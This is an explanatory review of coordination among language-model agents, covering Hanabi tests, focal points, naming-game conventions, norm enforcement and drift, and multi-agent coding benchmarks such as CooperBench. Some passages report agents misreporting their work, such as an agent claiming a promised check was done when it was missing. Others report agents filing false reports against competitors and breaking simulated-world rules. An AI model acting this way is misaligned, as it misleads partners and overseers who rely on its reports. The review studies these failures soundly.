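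*LLM-Hanabi* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether models understand the reasons for a hint. Each of 14 models played 30 to 50 games in a team of five copies of itself. For every hint, the copy giving it stated its reason and predicted how its partner would interpret the hint, and the partner said what it thought the reason was. Another language model then judged how well these statements matched.

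All 14 models were better at interpreting a partner's reason than at predicting how a partner would interpret their own. DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest game score, got 87 out of 100 on the first task and 68 on the second. Game scores correlated more strongly with skill at interpreting reasons (0.76) than with skill at predicting interpretations (0.58).

Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner accurately matters more for collaboration than predicting the partner's interpretations. The correlations cannot establish this, because a generally more capable model is likely to do better at all of these tasks. The statements also came from copies of the same model, which may be unusually good at guessing each other's reasons.

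The game scores are hard to compare with other tests. The text gives a maximum of 25, but the table uses a 100-point scale on which DeepSeek-R1 averages 30. If 100 points is a perfect game, this is 7.5 out of 25. Ramesh and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.2 in two-player games with a simple prompt, and they report that it scored only 6 on an earlier benchmark. Prompts and set-up can evidently affect a score as much as the choice of model does.

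A limited search of preprints found no complete-game scores for newer models. The existing scores cover only models from 2025 and earlier, so they don't show what the latest models can do.

### Choosing how much to leave unsaid

A richer code pays off only if the partner is likely to share it. Take the SAD agents' 23.97 points with themselves and 2.52 with each other, and compare these with the 20.85 that OBL level 1 earned in cross-play. If p is the chance that a partner shares the private code, the code does better when

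23.97 · p + 2.52 · (1 − p) > 20.85

or when p is above about 85%. This is only a rough guide, because the networks differed and OBL level 1 scores lower with partners trained in other ways. But it shows how confident an agent should be before it gives up literal communication for a gain of three points.

OBL's higher levels offer a better trade-off, with nearly the full benefit of conventions and little loss when agents from separate training runs play together. But the makers of the agents have to agree on a training method. If they can do that, they could also agree on the conventions themselves and publish them, as the hanab.live community does. People can also learn published conventions, and so can agents trained in other ways.

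Partners who meet repeatedly can establish a convention without agreeing on it in advance. Hu and colleagues note that people often adapt to each other and introduce conventions during a game, which OBL does not do. For the first few trips, A could introduce its pause by following it with the early turn that B already understands. If B starts choosing the correct shelf after the pause but before the turn, it may have learned what the pause means. With two shelves, B would choose correctly by luck on five trips in a row only once in 32 times, so after five such trips A could reasonably stop making the early turn.

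## How shared norms arise in groups of agents

A could teach B the meaning of its pause because the two robots kept meeting. Now suppose two robots that have never met must hand over a bin at one of five doors along a wall, and each must choose a door without hearing from the other. If both choose at random, they meet one time in five. But only the middle door has as many doors on its left as on its right. If each robot notices this and expects the other to notice it too, both choose the middle door and they meet every time.

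### Choices that stand out

The middle door is a *focal point*, Schelling's term for a choice that stands out to everyone who has to coordinate, whether or not it pays more. The lever worth 0.9 points in the Other-Play example was also a focal point, although it paid less than the other nine. People who have to name the same number between 1 and 100 as a stranger often choose 1, 50 or 100.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models find the same choices obvious. More than 20 models answered the same multiple-choice questions as people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had for a study published in 2010. One version of the instructions told players simply to pick an answer, another to guess what someone else would pick, and a third to try to match a partner. The score depended on the chance that two randomly chosen players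 gave the same answer. If seven players out of ten choose one option and three choose another, that chance is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9), or 53%.

The main comparison pooled seven openly released models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. When players were told only to pick an option, the models agreed with each other more than people did. When players had to guess or coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they favoured options in the middle while people used a wider range of cues. Telling the models to choose whatever was most culturally relevant to humans raised their scores to the human level or above.

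Longer reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list. The researchers had shuffled the list, so a partner that also chose the first option could easily end up with a different answer.

The models' lead in the "pick" version probably reflects their training more than coordination, since nobody had asked them to agree. Models from the same family agreed even more, because their answers varied less. Two such models might choose the same door without either considering its partner, and a person might still choose a different one.

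Aharon and colleagues also compared models with people more directly, in a game where two players divide up disks on a board. If both assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value, and if they disagree, each loses a fifth of it. With the basic prompt, the human players averaged 32 points against GPT-oss-120B and 19 against the smaller GPT-oss-20B. The human moves came from an earlier study, so neither side could adapt to the other.

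### A convention from many small meetings

A group can also settle on a convention when no option stands out. Researchers study this with the *naming game*, in which two randomly chosen members of a group each say a name. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't, then move on to other partners. No member sees what the whole group is doing.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 copies of the same language model. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three generations of Llama. Each agent could choose among ten letters and remembered its last five meetings. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. They were not told in the prompt that they belonged to a group.

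At first, few pairs chose the same letter. Then one letter became dominant, and by round 15 every group except those running Llama 2 had a shared convention. Groups of 200 reached one about as quickly, and groups also reached one when choosing from all 26 letters.

Some of the ten letters were more likely than others to become the shared one. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues tested a simpler version with only two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents began with no measurable preference. They almost always repeated their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. When both partners in a mismatch switch, the numbers of Qs and Ms in the group stay the same, so this habit alone favours neither letter.

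The difference appeared at the third meeting, where an agent that had failed with M and then Q chose M 85% of the time, while an agent that had failed with Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this, repeated over many meetings, gave M the advantage. The researchers call the result a *collective bias*, because testing a single agent at its first move would not reveal it.

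Shared training explains some of the agreement. When the whole alphabet was available, groups always settled on A because each agent preferred A from the start. Initial preferences can't explain all of the agreement, since Claude and Llama 2 agents had no detectable initial preference among the ten letters and still converged. But every agent in a group was a copy of the same model and responded to the same history in the same way. The study leaves groups that mix different models for future work.

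A newcomer could probably join a settled group quickly, because an agent that fails once tends to switch to its partner's letter. It could then predict what everyone says, but it would learn nothing about what any of them wants, because they all say the same letter in every meeting. A convention can reveal an intention only if agents act differently when their intentions differ, as A does when it pauses only on trips to the right-hand shelf.

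### How many agents it takes to change a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly the groups held their conventions by adding agents that always said the other letter. Once this *committed minority* was large enough, the whole group switched. The threshold is about 25% in experiments with people and between 10% and 40% in theoretical models. In the language-model groups it ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

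How shared norms arise also depends on which agents meet. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents that could meet only their neighbours in a network. To make simulations of this size practical, they used recorded probabilities of four models' responses to each possible memory instead of running the models live. In the most uneven network, where a few agents had many neighbours, a committed minority typically needed to make up 16% of the group if its members were placed at random. It needed 3% if they held the best-connected positions and 35% if they held the least connected.

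The network could even change which convention won. When any two GPT-4o agents could meet, "she" beat "he" in at least 95% of runs. When each agent had only four neighbours, "he" won in 71% to 100% of runs, depending on group size.

These figures describe the models and prompts tested, most of which are now old. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cautions that simulations of society that use language models are still unreliable, because the models' behaviour is inconsistent and biased.

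### Why norms need enforcement

A convention needs little enforcement by others, because an agent that says the wrong letter loses points at once. A norm often forbids something that would benefit the agent, such as leaving bins in a shared aisle, so whether agents follow it depends on how others react to violations.

When A and B shared an aisle, B could retaliate for itself. In a larger group, A may never meet the same victim twice, so bystanders have to react too. If they react reliably, a newcomer can expect A to clear its bins without knowing anything about A's goals. This enforcement makes conduct easier to predict, but only for observers who know about it.

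If everyone obeys an important rule, it can be hard to find out what would happen to an agent that broke it. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that harmless and apparently pointless rules help to solve this problem. They call these *silly rules* because obeying them brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, though the group may still consider them important.

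One example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend hours a day making arrows, and they smoke the feathers and use only dark ones. On nine hunting trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. Others mocked the one man who made his arrows longer and used bright feathers, and he didn't socialise with the rest of the village. Although his feathers had harmed no one, anyone watching could learn that the Awá react when someone breaks a rule.

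The argument rests on five premises:

1. A rule protects a victim only if a bystander is prepared to punish the offender.
2. Some members always punish and others never do, and those who punish enforce every rule alike.
3. Members don't know how many of the others are punishers, but they can learn this from each encounter. Punishers pay a small cost every time to show that they are ready to act.
4. Belonging to the group pays only if more than half of its members are punishers. When an important rule applies, the victim gains 1 point if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not.
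5. Silly rules add encounters without replacing any of the important ones, and the victim has nothing at stake in them.

Silly rules let members find out how well the group enforces its rules before they have risked much. Suppose 60% of a group are punishers, but a rumour has left everyone so unsure that each member's existing belief carries no more weight than two observations. After ten encounters, about 17% of members will have seen so few punishers that they wrongly think punishers are a minority. After a hundred, about 2% will. If nine encounters in ten involve silly rules, a member has a hundred encounters in the time it would otherwise take to have ten.

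Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents in this position. When agents lost little by showing they were ready to punish, about three-quarters of the groups in which 90% of the rules were silly survived, with 50 members left on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When the researchers instead lowered the true share of punishers to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up fastest. They count the faster breakup as an advantage too, because staying in such a group now did members more harm than good.

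Punishers also lose points by enforcing silly rules. In a group with 60% punishers, a member gains 0.2 points on average when it is the victim in an important encounter. It is the victim half the time, so each important encounter is worth 0.1 points to it. If a punisher loses 0.02 points per encounter and nine in ten encounters are silly, it loses 0.2 points for every important encounter, twice what it gains. With losses this high, groups with many silly rules collapsed even though their members already knew that most of the others were punishers.

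The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If members mock bright feathers but ignore food theft, the mockery makes the food seem safer than it is. The model also assumes that everybody knows the rules. A newcomer can therefore use silly rules to learn whether the group enforces its rules, but must learn what the rules are in some other way.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a related idea on agents that learned by trial and error. An early version appeared as *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), and the final study followed in 2022. The agents gathered berries and could punish each other for eating a forbidden kind. One kind was poisonous, but it made them ill only after a delay. Forbidding it helped them because punishment came sooner than the illness. Forbidding a harmless berry as well made them learn to enforce and obey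 the rules faster and more stably, probably because it gave them more practice. This benefit appeared in the middle of training. The agents were far simpler than today's language models.

Agents may not need to see punishment to learn a rule. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), newcomers assumed that the group had shared rules and inferred them from what experienced agents did. The rules persisted as members came and went. But these agents complied without threat, so the experiment does not explain why an agent would comply when it could gain by breaking a rule.

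### Norms among language-model agents

Language models can apparently develop ways to enforce norms through conversation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents formed *metanorms*, norms that call for punishing those who fail to punish. But punishment doesn't always affect agents as it affects people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gave agents in a public goods game the option to punish each other. In the original experiment, this option sustained people's contributions, but the agents contributed slightly less with it than without it. The amount of punishment an agent received in one round was also almost unrelated to how much it gave out in the next.

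Uniform behaviour alone doesn't show that a group has a norm. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), Muralidharan, Kwak and An had twelve copies of a model play a public goods game in groups of four. After each round, they privately asked every agent what members typically contributed and what members ought to contribute. They used four small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B.

The agents came to agree on which contributions were typical and which were proper, but they agreed more closely on what was typical. In the version with group discussion, the spread of their answers fell from 0.85 tokens to 0.10 for typical contributions and from 1.01 to 0.32 for proper ones. An observer of this group could predict what members would contribute more confidently than what they would approve of.

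Muralidharan and colleagues also replaced four of the twelve agents with newcomers that thought half the usual contribution was proper. When they did this after 20 rounds, the gap between newcomers and the rest almost closed within five rounds, but some of it remained when they did it after ten. So the norm, or at least the habit, influenced newcomers more once it was well established. But the newcomers ran the same model as the others, so shared training may have made it easier for them to fit in. Agents also saw their own answers to the questions in the next round, and the questioning alone raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of ten, so it changed the behaviour it was meant to measure.

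In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) invented norms so that a newcomer could not already know them. Two agents running GPT-5-nano discussed exam questions and followed an arbitrary rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". A newcomer running the much smaller Gemma-3 4B could see their reasoning only if its own message followed the rule. Otherwise, they answered "No response." Joining the discussion improved the newcomer's answers, which gave it a good reason to learn the rule.

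A memory of the last ten discussions was not enough for newcomers to fit the group's norm, even when a stronger model wrote their messages. They did better with an added component that worked out the norm and edited their messages to match, though success varied widely with the type of rule. Wynn and colleagues suggest that these components may favour patterns that the underlying model already writes fluently. If so, training would affect which norms a newcomer can pick up, including norms it has never seen.

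The researchers then gave individual members personal quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best copied the most quirks. In a further test, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and made some quirks long, such as opening with a sonnet. Newcomers kept copying the quirks, and both their answers and their compliance got worse. Children in comparable experiments copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside.

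The newcomers could have told the norm from the quirks by testing. If a newcomer has noticed four habits, one of which is the norm, it can adopt all four and then drop them one at a time. The other agents will stop answering when it drops the norm, so it needs at most three tests. But the models mostly copied what they saw instead of running such tests.

This method works only if agents are punished for real breaches. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), Ye and Steinhardt let agents report each other for breaking written rules and removed any reported agent immediately. Half the agents ran a model the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code. In simulations of social-media marketing and of competing chatbots, these agents filed false reports against competitors, and good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. The likelihood ratio of a removal was therefore close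 to 1, so a newcomer who saw one would learn almost nothing about what the rules forbade.

In a third simulation, about fishing in a shared lake, the same kind of agent reported mostly real offenders. Overfishing by others hurt its own catch, so it gained by getting the right agents removed. Ye and Steinhardt got better results by scoring each agent's reliability over time and penalizing repeated false reports more heavily. At the same rate of removing bad agents, their best version removed half as many good ones.

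### How a norm drifts

A whole group can judge actions against a moving baseline, like the one that hid A's small steps from B. Suppose the warehouse robots have a norm of leaving a metre of aisle clear, but each complains only when a gap is more than 5 cm narrower than the recent ones. If one robot in a hurry leaves 96 cm, the others may copy it, and after ten such steps the gap is 60 cm and no robot has complained. Unlike salami tactics, this can happen without any robot planning to take over the aisle.

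Human organisations drift in a similar way. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) traces the term "normalization of deviance" to a study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Each time people depart slightly from a safety rule and nothing bad happens, the next departure is easier to justify, and after enough repetitions they regard breaking the rule as normal.

Minor breaches can also weaken rules that nobody has broken. In the silly-rules model, a confident member behaves as if it had seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. If it then sees eleven breaches go unpunished, it estimates the share of punishers at 30/61, just under half, and expects important rules to go unenforced too. In practice, an agent should give small breaches less weight, because a bystander who would act against a serious offence may ignore a 4 cm breach.

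Someone can also push a group through intermediate steps on purpose. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured what share of a group had to be committed agents to move the group from one word to another, for each pair of eight words. In groups running a DeepSeek model, one change took 3% of the group, while the reverse took 63%. No number of committed agents could produce another change directly, but the group could still reach the same word by first adopting a different one. However, fewer than one in ten routes through a single intermediate word needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct change.

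There is little direct evidence of drift among language-model agents. *Emergence World* (2026) reports that Claude agents never broke the explicit rules when they had a simulated world to themselves, but broke them in 0.04% of their actions when they shared one with other models. That is one action in 2,500, so a few incidents could account for the change. Two agents running Gemini committed 216 of the 237 violations in the mixed world, which looks more like persistent rule-breaking by those two than drift across the whole group.

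A rule can also loosen as agents pass it on. In an example from *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026), "do not delete outside auth", which limits deletions to one part of a program, becomes "clean up irrelevant files". An agent that receives only the second version can follow it faithfully and still delete something the original rule protected. It would need the original wording to notice the change.

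## Language-model agents working on the same project

Developers often split a software project between several language-model agents. Each agent usually edits its own copy of the code, and a program such as Git merges the changes afterwards. Until the merge, an agent working this way can't see its partner's edits and has to rely on its partner's messages, whereas robot B could infer A's goal by watching A's path.

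*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of how two sensible changes can clash. A program looks up prices in a database. Agent A speeds it up by storing a copy of each price after the first lookup, and changes the existing update function so that a new price deletes the stored copy. Agent B, working from the old code, adds a function that changes many prices at once by writing straight to the database.

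Each change works by itself. But suppose that after the merge, someone looks up a price of 100 and a bulk update then cuts it to 80. The next lookup still returns 100, because B's function doesn't delete the stored copy. A's change means every price update must now delete that copy, but B had no way of knowing this.

Git reports no problem here because the two agents edited different lines. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes textual, build and semantic conflicts. A textual conflict stops the merge, a build conflict stops the merged program from compiling, and a semantic conflict lets the program run with parts that depend on contradictory assumptions. The wrong price is a semantic conflict, so it shows up only if someone runs a test that involves both changes.

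It is unclear how often agents' changes clash in ordinary work. Xia and colleagues had agents redo 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a web framework, and counted a clash only if a test passed with each change alone and failed with both. They found one clash in 834 runs. But human developers had already reviewed and merged the original changes, so the sample probably contained few incompatible pairs. When the researchers changed a function that an agent was relying on, 97% of runs produced a clash.

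### CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of agents that can talk to each other. It has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents add different features to the same version of a library. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the researchers checked that the library could contain both. But the code for the two features tends to overlap, and in 77% of tasks the researchers' own solutions conflict when merged.

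Each agent sees only the description of its own feature. It can message its partner at any time and has up to 100 actions to finish.

To score a task, the researchers merge the two sets of changes. If the merge fails, they try keeping both versions of the conflicting lines, then use a small language model to resolve trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent adds both features. The table gives the share of the 652 tasks that succeeded.

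| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Khatua and colleagues report that two agents working together with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent doing both parts, though the counts behind the table give a slightly higher rate. One agent working alone failed more than half the tasks, so many of the two-agent failures may have had nothing to do with coordination.

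In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

### Why messages didn't help

Agents spent as much as 20% of their steps on messages. For most models, messages significantly reduced merge conflicts, but they didn't significantly change the success rate of any model.

The scoring procedure explains part of this. If the researchers had accepted only ordinary merges, GPT-5 pairs would have succeeded on 13.9% of tasks without messages and 20.4% with them. After the extra attempts to repair conflicts, the rate was 27.9% in both cases. So for GPT-5, messages mainly prevented conflicts that the researchers could repair anyway.

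Pairs of agents that included a plan in their first message had merge conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. Planning may not be the cause. Better models may both plan earlier and make fewer conflicting edits, or some pairs of features may be easier to plan for because they overlap less. The pattern held at seven of eight difficulty levels, so easy tasks are less likely to explain it, but showing that planning reduced conflicts would require an experiment that randomly assigned some pairs to start with a plan.

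Khatua and colleagues also read through 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- In 42%, an agent had a false expectation about its partner. The partner had clearly described its work, but the agent carried on as if that work wasn't happening.
- In 32%, an agent broke a commitment.
- In 26%, the agents communicated poorly, for example by leaving questions unanswered.

With only 50 runs, each percentage could easily be off by more than ten points, so the order of the causes is uncertain.

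In one example of a false expectation, an agent said that it would edit a file and call a function its partner was writing. The partner said exactly where it would put the list that this function used. Both had the information they needed, but the first agent wrote its code as if the partner's code wouldn't exist, and the merge failed.

In the example of a broken commitment, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 that would run before anything else in a function. It later reported the check as done, with a tick beside it. The partner relied on this report, but the check was missing from the merged code. The partner could be sure only that the agent had sent the report, because it couldn't look at the agent's copy of the code to verify it.

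In one example of poor communication, an agent described two ways of resolving a conflict and asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" Its partner never answered, and the two continued with different assumptions.

### Agreeing where to edit and what to write

Agents can also exchange many relevant messages and still leave out the detail that matters. One CooperBench task involves Jinja, a library for generating web pages. Jinja has a function that groups items by a property such as city. One agent had to add a setting called `case_sensitive`, to control whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same group. The other had to add `reverse`, to list the groups in the opposite order. Both settings belong in the function's *signature*, the line of code that lists the inputs it accepts.

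The agents exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, almost all about which lines each would edit. The second agent put both settings in its own version of the signature to avoid a conflict. But it reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default, when the first agent's feature required it to be off, and the task failed.

Khatua and colleagues call the agreement about lines *spatial coordination* and the missing agreement about behaviour *semantic coordination*. Spatial coordination stops two agents from overwriting each other's edits, but neither agent can learn from it what the other's code will do. The price example shows this, since the edits there never overlapped.

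The researchers think that a single message giving the correct default would have prevented the failure. That may be optimistic, because the second agent's report contained the wrong default and the first agent didn't object. A test that grouped "CA" with "ca" would have caught the mistake whether or not anyone read the message carefully.

### Results with newer models

CooperBench (2026), the project that runs the benchmark of the same name, repeated the test in May 2026 with GPT-5.5. This time the two agents could share their code through Git. The project also tried teams with a shared task list, a shared notepad and a lead agent that combined both agents' work.

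| Set-up | Success | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal agents sharing code | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Lead and member | 61% | 4 min 23 s |
| Lead and member, without formal messages | 62% | 4 min 6 s |

The gap between one agent and two equal agents shrank from about 20 percentage points to 5, but the improvement seems to come more from sharing code than from the newer model. In a follow-up on about 50 tasks, CooperBench (2026) reports that two agents that shared no code succeeded 27% of the time, again about half the single agent's rate of 51%.

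*Relic* (2026) reports a similar result for Claude Opus 4.6. On 47 tasks, one agent succeeded 26 times and two equal agents succeeded 13 times. Two agents succeeded 28 times when they used the Relic system, in which agents turn recurring problems into rules that software enforces.

The *Relic* study also found that in 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks, the tests required something that the instructions didn't specify or even contradicted. For example, one feature description named a setting `compress`, while the test called it `compression`. Leaving out these tasks raises every score and improves Relic's own ranking, but the GPT-5.5 set-ups stay in the same order, with the lead-and-member team first and one agent ahead of two equal agents.

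None of these CooperBench results covers the newest models. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested some newer ones in a different arrangement, where a main agent can decide when to create helpers. They ran 354 coding tasks with and without helpers on Codex (using GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) and Kimi Code (Kimi K3).

On average, agents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens with helpers as without. On short repair tasks, Claude Code succeeded 59% of the time with helpers and 83% without. On 26 tasks to build a whole library from a description, Codex succeeded 15 times with helpers and 9 without, while Kimi Code succeeded 12 times with helpers and 15 without. So newer models can benefit from dividing up work, but not reliably.

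### Seeing a partner's work and using it

Sharing work helps only if agents act on what they see. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) examined this in debates, where agents answer a question, read each other's answers and then revise their own. The questions covered subjects including medicine, finance, ethics and programming. The agents ran on openly released models, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B, and didn't edit shared code.

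Of 3,211 debates in which agents ended with a wrong answer after more than one round, 94.9% included a failure to recover from an error, such as ignoring a correction, and 83.4% included a problem with how the group reached agreement, such as settling too early. Increasing the group from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. Letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 75% to 36% on two sets of questions.

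The 94.9% figure is less striking than it looks, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover. A more useful comparison is with 500 successful debates, of which 91% also contained at least one error but only 37% contained a failure to recover. This comparison is imperfect too, because the researchers labelled failed debates from summaries of what had gone wrong, whereas the model that labelled successful ones didn't know how they had ended.

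Ignoring a correction resembles the false expectations in CooperBench, since in both cases the agent has the information and doesn't use it. But the debates can't show how often this happens when agents write code together.

### Stating intentions and dividing up files

The simplest remedy is for agents to announce what they are going to do, but CooperBench compared pairs with and without messages and found no significant gain in success, even though messaging took up to a fifth of the agents' steps. Removing a more formal set of fixed request-and-reply messages from the GPT-5.5 lead-and-member teams also left success about the same, and it saved 17 seconds per task.

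*Claim Plane* (2026) proposes that agents declare their intended changes to a separate program, which checks whether the declarations are compatible before it accepts any edits. In the price example, A could declare that it was changing how the code stores and updates prices. This would reveal the problem before B wrote its function, if A described the change broadly enough.

Dividing code among agents is difficult because they often don't know in advance what they will have to change. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) reports this problem in a series of small tests with GPT-5.5, in which a planning agent tried to give each worker its own part of the code. On 14 tasks with closely linked features, 12 of the merges had conflicts and only two tasks succeeded, compared with five when one agent did everything.

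Giving each agent its own part of a project suits work that is already separable. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 of 14 people who ran coding agents in parallel divided the code and tasks so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output. The agents then need few messages, but somebody has to find a suitable division. In a simple CooperBench trial with independent tasks, working in parallel cut the time from 8.0 to 4.1 seconds, and both features worked.

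Agents that divide a project cleanly still have to combine the parts. Li and colleagues describe a run in which Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a tool for processing biological sequences. The main agent assigned 20 helpers separate commands to write, then waited for all of them to finish. Only two had reported back when time ran out. The main agent never checked the combined program, which lacked one of its main commands and passed 92 of 440 tests.

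### Commitments that a partner can check

An agent can make a promise more useful by pasting the exact interface it intends to provide. If it writes `case_sensitive: bool = False` instead of "I'll add the case setting", its partner knows the setting's name, type and default. A promise that is precise enough, or backed by enough evidence, for a partner to verify is called a *checkable commitment*. The partner still can't see whether the promised line exists in the other agent's copy of the code, but it can write code that relies on that line, and a test can check the merged code against the promise.

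Xia and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that this kind of precision helps. In their simplest tasks, an agent wrote code that called four functions while a scripted change altered some of them. A message of about 130 tokens, giving the new names, inputs or outputs, reduced the average number of clashes from 2.50 to 0.04. On tasks built around real Django functions, where 97% of runs had clashed, 82% succeeded with a similar message.

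Reading 130 tokens takes little compute, but the researchers generated these messages from a finished change, so they were complete and accurate. An agent halfway through its work might send an interface that it later alters. It would then have to send a correction, and its partner would have to notice it. The experiment didn't test messages that agents wrote for each other while working.

Software can also enforce agreements between agents. After repeated interface problems, one team described in *Relic* adopted a rule that an agent must compare any interface change with the written specification and provide up-to-date test results before approving it. In a separate experiment, new agents received rules from earlier teams. They passed 35% of test cases when they had the rules only as text and 41% when software also enforced them, though the gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to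 16 points. Enforcement didn't noticeably change the number of tokens used.

### Change logs

A change log helps an agent follow what its partner has done, especially if it lists every difference from the version both started with. Because that version stays fixed, small edits remain visible in the log, whereas robot B missed small changes because it compared each reading only with the previous one.

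CooperBench has tested aids similar to such a log, but not the log by itself. In a trial of about 50 tasks, the full lead-and-member team succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 42% without the shared task list and 33% without the shared notepad. The list was less clearly useful to equal agents that already shared code. Adding it lowered success from 56% to 48% in Codex and raised it from 42% to 50% in a simpler agent program, but both differences are small enough to be chance.

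Logs also take up agents' attention. The simpler program originally showed each agent the whole task list before every step, about 17 times per task. When the program showed the list only after it had changed, the success rate averaged 58% over two runs, up from 50%. But an earlier run of the original program had also scored 58%, so the increase may be noise.

Agents that share code can copy too much from each other. In 32% of the GPT-5.5 runs with two equal agents, both submitted identical code. According to CooperBench, they had pulled in each other's changes and ended up with the solution to only one of the two features.

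A shared log helps only if agents write in it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents had a shared store but no instruction to coordinate. GPT-6 Astra agents coordinated in all 50 trials, GPT-5.4-mini agents in 26 of 49, and agents running a Google Pro model in none. In the main study, the difference was mostly in whether agents wrote to the store, rather than whether they read it.

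### Testing the combined work

An *integration test* runs the merged program, so it can reveal a clash that neither agent thought to mention and that inspecting the edited lines would not reliably find. In one CooperBench trial of 50 tasks, 22 failed even though Git had merged the changes cleanly.

In the lead-and-member teams, the lead merged the other agent's changes with its own, reran the tests and made repairs. This took a median of 2 minutes 12 seconds after the other agent had finished, about half the total time. It also made the team dependent on the lead, and most of the team's remaining failures came from merged code that wouldn't run.

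*CooperAgents* tried having the agents work in turn, which avoids merging. The first agent adds its feature and writes a short test for it. The second starts from the first agent's finished code and must keep that test passing while it adds its own feature. In the price example, A's test could change a price by every available method and check that the next lookup was correct.

On 14 tasks where the second agent had often broken the first agent's feature, handing over a test raised the number of successes from five to eight. Successes fell from nine to eight on 14 other tasks where this hadn't happened, and from five to four on a mixed set of ten. These are single runs on small sets, so differences of one task mean little. CooperBench attributes the falls to the extra work of running tests when there was nothing to fix.

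Working in turn helped even without the tests. In seven of 28 tasks, splitting the work between parallel agents broke a feature that a single agent had got right. This never happened when the second agent started from the first agent's finished code. The agents lost the time they could have saved by working simultaneously, but the second no longer had to guess what the first would write.
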